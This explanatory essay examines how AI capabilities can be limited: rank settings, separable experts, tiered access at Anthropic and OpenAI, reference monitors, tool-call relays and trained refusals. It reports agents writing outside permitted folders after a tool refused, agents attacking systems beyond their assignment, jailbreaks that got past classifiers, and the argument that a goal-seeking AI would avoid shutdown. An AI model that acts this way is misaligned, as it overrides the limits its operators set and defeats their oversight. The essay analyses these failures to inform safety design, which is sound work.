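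In an appendix, they write that repeated queries and searches for better prompts cannot recover a suppressed ability unless the setting goes up. In their impact statement, they write more cautiously that adaptive prompting or further training may recover suppressed abilities. The cautious claim is better supported, because a restricted model still gives some probability to every token. The formula for repeated tries therefore still applies, with a smaller p. Nobody has measured how much smaller p becomes for a dangerous ability in a strong model.

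A lower setting might make a model more willing to help with something harmful, because the pieces it leaves out might be ones the model needs to recognise and refuse a harmful request. A model that lost those pieces along with some of its knowledge of chemistry could be more dangerous than the original. The ordering of the settings does not prevent this, because it means only that a higher setting could reproduce a lower one if someone adjusted its extra pieces, and nobody adjusts them in use. The experiments used puzzles and exam questions and did not test whether lower settings make a model more willing to help with harmful requests.

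The method is most useful when the developer runs the model and users can only send requests, because anyone with a copy of the weights could set g to its maximum. Rauba and colleagues warn that companies could use such controls for hidden censorship or for discriminatory tiers of access. They recommend pairing the controls with transparency and outside testing.

### Experts that can be left out

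Rank is hard to interpret because training determines what each piece does. A developer can instead build the model from parts whose contents are known in advance. *FlexOlmo* (2025), from the research institute Ai2, describes a language model made of "experts", which are sets of weights that different organisations train separately on their own private data. The organisations contribute the experts without sharing the data. A routing mechanism combines the experts without joint training, and whoever runs the model can include or exclude each one when answering, without further training.

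The researchers tested this with public text and seven specialised datasets that stood in for private ones. Combining an expert trained on public text with the specialised experts improved performance by a relative 41% on average. The combined model also did better than a standard model of the same general type that used the same amount of computation and was trained on all the data without restrictions. Separate training therefore did not reduce performance in this case, which answers a common objection to building a model in parts.

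*FlexOlmo* is meant to respect the wishes of data owners, not to prevent misuse. If a publisher licenses its chemistry textbooks only to certain universities, the operator could include the expert trained on them for requests from those universities and exclude it for everyone else. This is much like an access list, with the expert as a named object that has an owner. The guarantee for excluded users is simple, because the remaining experts never trained on the textbooks. Gradient routing offers a weaker guarantee, because the rest of the network can learn from text with a missing or wrong label.

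However, the guarantee covers only the data. If public websites explain the same chemistry, the model can still answer questions about it without the publisher's expert. To withhold that ability, the developer would also have to filter the chemistry out of the public text. The developer must also choose the experts before training them, whereas rank settings can be added to a finished model.

### Access tiers at Anthropic and OpenAI

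The leading developers currently put users into tiers and give approved users a less restricted model, rather than using either of these methods. For most tiers, the restrictions are in the safeguards, not the weights.

In June 2026, Anthropic launched the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5 for the general public and as Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. With Fable, separate classifiers flag requests related to hacking, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing one. An older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers flagged requests instead, and Anthropic tells the user. Mythos lacks the hacking safeguards. Anthropic also planned a programme for biology researchers that would lift the biology and chemistry safeguards but keep those for hacking.

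The arrangement was the same in November, when *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) again described the two as one underlying model. In October, Anthropic had expanded its scheme for security professionals to three tiers. According to *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), every tier includes its most capable models, and the programme offers approved users "reduced blocking classifiers".

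As of August 2026, OpenAI's Daybreak programme had two tiers above ordinary access to the model GPT-5.6 Sol, one that changes the safeguards and one that changes the weights. According to OpenAI, Daybreak Blue removes the system that screens cybersecurity requests, but Sol still refuses some, such as requests to break into a live system as a test. Those refusals come from the model itself, so OpenAI trained a separate model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, to refuse less often and do better at certain tasks. It is available only through Daybreak Red. According to OpenAI's documentation page *Daybreak Red*, it has its own model name and requires separate approval.

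| User | Model | Restrictions on cybersecurity requests |
|---|---|---|
| General public, Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | Classifiers pass flagged requests to a weaker model |
| Approved cyberdefenders, Anthropic | Claude Mythos 5, the same model | Those classifiers are off |
| General public, OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | Screening system and trained refusals |
| Daybreak Blue, OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | Trained refusals only |
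| Daybreak Red, OpenAI | GPT-5.6-Cyber, trained separately | Fewer trained refusals |

Much of what the top tier, Red, gave its users was a model more willing to help. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* reports that GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95% of a set of sensitive requests. But it did worse than Sol at finding vulnerabilities and writing reports, according to The Next Web, and Sol with Blue access did best on the standard version of ExploitBench, a test of attacking software. An ordinary Sol user was therefore using a model with most of the same skills, behind two layers of safeguards.

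### What a tier protects

Passing a flagged request to Opus 4.8 is a simple version of what Rauba and colleagues propose, with two settings instead of thousands. The classifiers are the monitor, the rule for flagged requests is the allocator, and the switch to another model is the enforcer. An attacker who gets past Opus 4.8's own safeguards still has only a weaker model. Switching models is cruder than changing the rank, but it is already in use with very capable models, and developers can test the weaker model thoroughly in advance. Anthropic said at launch that the classifiers were deliberately cautious and sometimes flagged harmless requests, though they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions.

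If the classifiers miss a request, the user gets the full model. Before the launch, Anthropic offered outside testers rewards for finding a universal jailbreak. More than 1,000 hours of testing produced none, though AISI had made progress towards one. Soon after the launch, a jailbreak technique prompted US export controls, and Anthropic suspended access to both models for a time. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that Fable returned with a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. A developer can repair this kind of limit in weeks without retraining the model, but until then anyone who knows the technique can use abilities that the developer meant to withhold.

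Tiers are more like a security clearance than need-to-know access, because the company checks who the users are and then relaxes the safeguards for a whole field of work. A security tester hired to examine one bank gets the same help with attacking any other bank, and so does a thief who takes over the tester's account. Anthropic's plan for biologists is a little narrower, because it would keep the hacking safeguards in place. By default, OpenAI accepts programmatic requests to its newest Red model only from approved networks, which makes a stolen password less useful.

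OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*, published in November 2026, describes a model trained to find exploitable flaws while staying within the scope that researchers set. The training is an attempt to limit the model's help to that one job. The model is a version of GPT-6 Astra, whose full cyber abilities OpenAI had already reserved for a limited group of testers (Fried, 2026, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities*). OpenAI introduced the new training in response to a July incident in which agents in its test environments broke into the AI company Hugging Face while working on an assigned task.

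Riley (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber*, describes the test that OpenAI built afterwards. The model gets a difficult assignment on a network that also contains deliberately vulnerable services outside the assignment. Without safety instructions, GPT-5.6-Cyber attacked those services in 5.51% of runs and GPT-6 Cyber in 0.07%. With the instructions, GPT-6 Cyber attacked them in none. GPT-6 Cyber is much less likely to go outside its assignment, but a careful customer would still block connections to everything except the agreed targets.

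Removing the outer safeguards for approved users also means relying more on the refusals trained into the model, which can weaken from one version to the next. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes how outside testers tried several variants of the model with the same weights but different safeguards. When the biology classifiers were off, an early variant rarely refused requests in a test about evading biosecurity screening, unlike earlier models such as GPT-6 Astra. SecureBio reported this to OpenAI, which supplied an updated variant that refused every request. The variants with full safeguards had refused throughout, so testing only the version meant for the public would not have revealed the problem.

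## Who enforces the limit, and on what kind of system

The early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra had lost a refusal that earlier models had. When developers train a refusal into a model, any later change to the model can also change the refusal. Updating a program does not remove a kernel's rule, because the rule is not part of the program.

### The reference monitor

Two of the other design principles in Saltzer and Schroeder's list concern the mechanism that enforces a limit. Complete mediation means checking every access to every object, including during startup, crash recovery and maintenance. Saltzer and Schroeder were suspicious of systems that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, since the owner may have changed the rules in the meantime. Economy of mechanism means keeping the design small and simple. A flaw that opens an unwanted route to a file causes no trouble in normal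 use, so someone has to find it by reading the code line by line, which is practical only if there isn't much code.

A panel working for the US Air Force had put similar ideas together three years earlier, and Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, wrote up its findings. Its members included Edwards and Glaser, the men whom Saltzer and Schroeder's work credits with least privilege and default-deny. The Air Force wanted people with different clearances to share one computer. The panel worried most about a malicious user who had a genuine account and could write programs. Its answer was a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what that program may do. The mechanism has to meet three requirements:

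- The system always invokes it. If some programs can skip the check, they become part of the security mechanism and must meet the other two requirements themselves.
- Nobody can tamper with it.
- It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Otherwise they can't know whether it works correctly in every case.

Anderson applied these requirements to GCOS III, the operating system of a large Honeywell computer. A hardware register kept each user's program inside its own area of memory. But for input and output, the program had to call the operating system, most of which ran with that check switched off. The operating system itself could not count as the monitor because it had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse completely. Teams of testers had also broken into it several times. Anderson added that if a team failed to break into a system, the system's security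 would still be unknown.

### Checks outside the model

Software that checks an agent's tool calls can come close to meeting all three requirements. *Causality Laundering* (2026) describes ARM, a relay between a model and its tools. Every tool call passes through the relay, which runs as a separate process so that the agent can't change its rules. It applies four layers of fixed checks that people can analyse one at a time. But the relay can check every action only if the agent has no other route to the outside world, which depends on how the customer installs it.

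Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI in *Ring-0 by Default* and found that these popular coding agents do not meet this condition. Gemini CLI's file tool refused to write outside the project's folder even in the most permissive mode, but its command line had no such check. In all five runs with a real model, the model used the command line to write a file outside the folder, in four of them after the file tool had refused. In the permissive mode, all three agents could also rewrite their own settings files, though the researchers did not test whether the agents then used the new settings.

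A monitor at the tools detects only the actions the agent declares. One remedy is to put the check where everything the agent does must pass. The monitor in *Kairos* (2026) works at the host computer's input and output, and an isolation layer blocks every other channel.

In *Agenra*, Ammanaghatta Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026) focused on whether anyone can be sure the monitor is correct. They wrote its core in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs about a program. The core also counts earlier calls, so it can allow one message to Alice and refuse a second, which Progent's rules could not do. The customer still has to trust the compiler, the software that translates the rules for the core, and the tools' descriptions of what they do.

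The rules can also be wrong in ways that are hard to see. Suppose an agent may delete files A and B once each, and the monitor always uses up the first permission in its list that fits. The permission for B comes first. An administrator widens it to cover either file, expecting this to be harmless. Now deleting A uses up the widened permission, so the agent can no longer delete B but can delete A again. Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues built checks that catch such mistakes when someone revises a policy, but their monitor cannot enforce a rule that the policy omits.

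### Missing knowledge and reduced computation

If a model lacks a piece of knowledge, no safeguard is needed to protect that knowledge, and no prompt can extract it. Saltzer and Schroeder list ignorance, along with contracts and barbed wire fences, among the things outside a computer that might provide part of the protection.

Such a limit is not tamper-proof, since further training can supply the missing knowledge and a user can put it in the prompt. It is also hard to verify, because a developer who tries and fails to draw out the knowledge has not proved that it is absent, just as Anderson's unsuccessful testers had not proved that a system was secure.

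The rank limit that Rauba and colleagues proposed meets Anderson's requirements better. The software applies it on every forward pass, a prompt cannot change the setting, and the code that leaves out part of a matrix can be short. Its weaknesses are that nobody knows how rank relates to ability and that users can deceive the allocator. Users can also deceive Anthropic's classifiers for Claude Fable. The classifiers have the advantage of being separate from the model they guard, but they are also trained, and nobody can analyse one completely.

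### When the model guards itself

Trained refusal meets none of the three requirements. The weights that would generate a harmful answer also produce the refusal, so there is no separate check. Fine-tuning can change those weights, sometimes by accident. The mechanism is also as large as the model.

An attacker's text therefore reaches the guard directly. The UK NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* says that current language models enforce no security boundary between instructions and data inside a prompt. Li, Huang and colleagues conclude that rules in a prompt also fail all of Anderson's requirements.

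Using a second model as the guard solves part of the problem. Claude Code and Codex CLI can both use a model to approve or refuse the agent's actions. When Li, Huang and colleagues cut off this model's replies or made them malformed, both products blocked the action, as a default-deny system should. The model also approved nearly all of the harmless actions they tried. However, its input contains text that the agent controls, which in Codex CLI includes the agent's own justification for the action. The researchers did not test whether an agent could persuade the model to approve harmful actions.

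Trained refusal is still useful. Saltzer and Schroeder described older systems that had features to prevent mistakes but no real protection, so anyone who got past those features had probably done so on purpose. They did not count such features as security. Refusals likewise stop many people who ask for something harmful without much effort to disguise it, and can also cover requests that no rule anticipated. As *Kairos* points out, whether an action is authorised often depends on intentions that nobody can specify in advance, so a monitor that can only allow or refuse will sometimes block legitimate work or let an attack through. A model that understands the request may judge it better, even though it is a poor last line of defence.

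### Accidents and persistent agents

How strong the enforcement has to be depends on what the program will do when it meets a limit. Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that least privilege "primarily" limits damage from accidents and errors, so it is useful even when there is no attacker. If an agent that can write to only one folder misreads a file name, it can't delete the family photographs in another folder. A fairly weak barrier is enough against such accidents, because a program that has gone wrong by accident isn't trying to get around it.

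Anderson thought that the designers of commercial operating systems had assumed any apparent violation was a mistake, so their controls limited the damage from mistakes but did little to stop a user who meant harm. He saw little chance of making such a system secure by adding protection afterwards.

The model that Li, Huang and colleagues ran in Gemini CLI had a file to write, and when one tool refused, it usually tried another. It was not malfunctioning, and nothing in the experiment suggests that it was hostile. An ordinary program reports an error or stops when it is refused. Developers want agents to be more persistent, because a user who asks for a train ticket does not want the agent to give up when the first website is down. But a persistent agent can also try to get around a limit, even when nobody involved wants to cause harm.

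### Avoiding the search for a way out

Yudkowsky's proposals for advanced AI address this problem by trying to prevent the search for a way around the limit. Arbital's *Non-adversarial principle* is that an AI should be designed so that it never comes into conflict with its operators. In particular, nobody should run a computation that searches for ways to hurt them. If an AI is not ready to use the internet, its builders should first ask how to make an AI that would do nothing there even if it got access. They may still disconnect the computer as a fallback, just as a nuclear power station has a containment building even though its operators do not plan to let the core melt.

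Arbital's *Directing, vs. limiting, vs. opposing* distinguishes three approaches to the internet example:

- Directing: the AI has good enough aims and understanding to use the internet safely.
- Limiting: the AI doesn't think about using the internet, because its programmers have not put that subject on the list of permitted ones.
- Opposing: the programmers disconnect the computer, so that an AI looking for a way online will fail to find one.

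A sandbox, an isolated environment for running a program, is a form of opposing. So are capability tokens and tool checks when the program they constrain tries to get more access than it has. In all of these cases, the system can still search for a way out, and safety depends on it finding none. The designers therefore have to foresee every route a very capable system might discover. Minimal cognition is a form of limiting. If the AI never searches outside engineering, its builders don't have to anticipate what it would find there.

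Arbital also proposes an "omnipotence test": would an AI cause a disaster if it suddenly became all-powerful and all-knowing? An AI with bad aims would fail if it were held back only by its permissions or by missing knowledge, because the test removes both limits. An AI that did not look beyond its task might pass. Filtering the training data and limiting what an AI thinks about can therefore look similar in practice but give quite different protection.

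Limiting thought in this way is difficult, as the example of an off switch shows. Suppose an AI's only goal is to fetch coffee. It can't fetch coffee if it's switched off, so a sufficiently clever search for ways to fetch coffee will also find ways to avoid being switched off. If the programmers add a goal of having an off switch, the AI may still have reason to stop people from pressing it. If they add a goal of being switched off when people want that, the AI may try to influence what people want.

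They could instead try to keep the AI from thinking about the switch at all. But the switch is part of the world, and an AI that looks for the best explanation of its observations will tend to include it. Arbital says that nobody knows how to prevent this by dividing the world into domains, and calls implementing the principle a major open problem. Entanglement therefore affects what the AI thinks about as well as what it can do.

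Arbital's argument for the principle is that people are responsible for every computation their AI runs, so they should not choose to run a harmful one. This fits a program whose programmers write its search procedures. It fits a language model less well, because its developers choose the training data and what to reward, and the resulting weights may carry out searches that nobody chose. The developers can still follow the advice in Yudkowsky's *The AI must tolerate your safety measures* (2017) and ask whether each safety measure will set the AI against its programmers. For example, a coding agent that cannot write to a folder its task requires has a reason to look for another way in. Giving it that access, or a different task, might be safer than strengthening the barrier.

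### Whether less ability is always safer

All of these proposals assume that a less capable AI is less dangerous. The corresponding claim about permissions is nearly a matter of logic. If everything else stays the same, removing a permission from a program doesn't let it do anything new, so the worst possible outcome cannot get worse.

The same argument gives some support to limiting abilities. A model that knows less chemistry can provide less harmful information, and a model that is worse at hacking finds fewer ways out of a network. The benefit does not depend on knowing the model's aims, which is important when nobody can check them reliably.

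But a model also uses its abilities to decide what to do. An agent that had never read about invoice fraud might be less likely to question a forged bill. Claude Mythos 5 attacked real systems while writing that it was in a simulation, and it might have stopped if it had been better at telling a simulation from reality. Claude Opus 4.7, however, recognised that its target was a real company and carried on. The ability to tell tests from real use could also help a deceptive model behave well only during tests, which is one reason Barez and colleagues suggested removing knowledge about testing.

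The best experimental evidence that ignorance can do harm concerns offensive language. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, suspected that a model has trouble avoiding insults if it has seen too few of them to form a clear concept of an insult. They measured how entangled a concept is with others as follows:

E_i = the largest value of |v_i · v_j| for any other concept j

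Here v_i is the unit vector that represents concept i in the model's activations. If E_i is 0, a developer can push the activations along v_i without affecting the other concepts. If E_i is close to 1, suppressing concept i will also disturb at least one other concept. In a toy network that had to fit 12 features into four dimensions, features that were rare in the training data were the most entangled, and they became less entangled as the researchers added more examples.

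The researchers then trained versions of Olmo-1B, a language model with about a billion weights. They used the same amount of clean web text for each version and added text from 4chan, an online forum known for abuse, in proportions from 0% to 25%. They then gave some versions a written instruction to be respectful and steered others, which means shifting the model's internal numbers away from toxicity as it writes. The table gives toxicity scores out of 100 on one set of prompts, followed by the model's error in predicting ordinary text.

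| Treatment after training | Clean data only | With 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 (2.60) | 49.5 (2.62) |
| Written instruction | 32.1 (2.62) | 29.1 (2.62) |
| Weak steering | 36.3 (2.63) | 16.3 (2.65) |
| Medium steering | 28.3 (2.72) | 8.2 (2.85) |
| Strong steering | 19.8 (2.88) | 2.6 (3.23) |

The model trained on 4chan data was more toxic than the clean model without steering, but much less toxic after steering. Weak steering made it less toxic than strong steering made the clean model, and did far less damage to its predictions. A common method of training on human preferences also worked better on it, lowering its toxicity to 27.5, compared with 38.9 for the clean model. The benefit of steering began to shrink when 4chan made up more than 10% of the training data.

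Li, Chen and colleagues also attacked the models with automatically generated jailbreaks. With strong steering, the jailbreaks succeeded 38.5% of the time against the 4chan model and 46% against the clean one. The test used only 200 harmful requests, so the difference could be due to chance.

This is good evidence against removing everything unpleasant from the training data, but it doesn't show that a model must know how to make a pathogen before it can refuse to help with one. Being offensive is a tendency, whereas a dangerous recipe is a fact that the model may lack. Rathi and Radford's models learned to refuse medical questions even though the researchers had filtered out nearly all medical text, so a model can recognise a subject without knowing much about it.

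Someone who had the weights could run the model without the steering, and it would then be more offensive than if the developers had used only clean data (first row of the table). The extra knowledge therefore makes the model safer only if the steering stays in place, and the developer controls that only while the weights remain private.

A developer can also put the knowledge in a separate classifier. One trained to recognise dangerous biology can screen requests for a model with little knowledge of it, and the classifier can't write out a recipe even if a user fools it. This preserves most of the benefit of limiting what the answering model knows. It would not help when the model itself needs the knowledge to make good decisions, as an agent might need knowledge of fraud to spot a fraudulent invoice in the middle of a job.

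### Security as a model for machine learning

Some critics reject the whole comparison with computer security. Arbital's *AI safety mindset* recommends thinking about an AI much as a security engineer thinks about an attacker, because both may find flaws that the designer missed. One critic of Yudkowsky replies that most fields are not like security, and that machine learning has its own peculiarities. A cryptographic protocol usually fails if someone swaps two of its steps, but neural networks can tolerate surprisingly rough changes to their parts.

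The critic's main argument is that training a model is unlike defending against an adversary. A defence that blocks 99% of new attacks will soon block almost none, because attackers learn what gets through. But if a training method gives an AI good values 99% of the time, the training process will not adapt to make the method fail more often, so the developers have nearly solved the problem. The critic accepts that users attack models and that an AI with bad aims would be an adversary, but holds that alignment research is meant to avoid creating such an AI and that a design able to withstand one is probably impossible. Yudkowsky also wants to avoid creating one, so the two disagree mainly about how hard that is.

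Training is neutral, but it can be seen as a search through possible programs for one that scores well. Developers need to consider which other programs might score well, including ones with aims they did not intend. *Useful Does Not Mean Secure* compares this to building a bridge. A flawed bridge may fall down, but a flawed AI might look for further weaknesses and hide them until it could exploit them all at once, in which case fixing each problem as it appears would be too slow.

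A reply to that essay takes a position between the two. It accepts that nothing works against the developers while they train the model, but argues that a random failure during training could produce a model that works against them afterwards, when the failure would be hard to correct. The developers would therefore need a very low failure rate, but not a design that could withstand a powerful attacker. On this view, a 99% success rate might not be enough. If each new system had an independent 1% chance of turning out badly, the chance of at least one failure among 50 systems would be about 40%.

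The critic's argument is strongest when applied to how to give a model good aims. It is a weak argument against restricting the tools of an agent that reads strangers' emails, because the people who write malicious emails do adapt. It also doesn't weaken the case for limits that prevent accidents.
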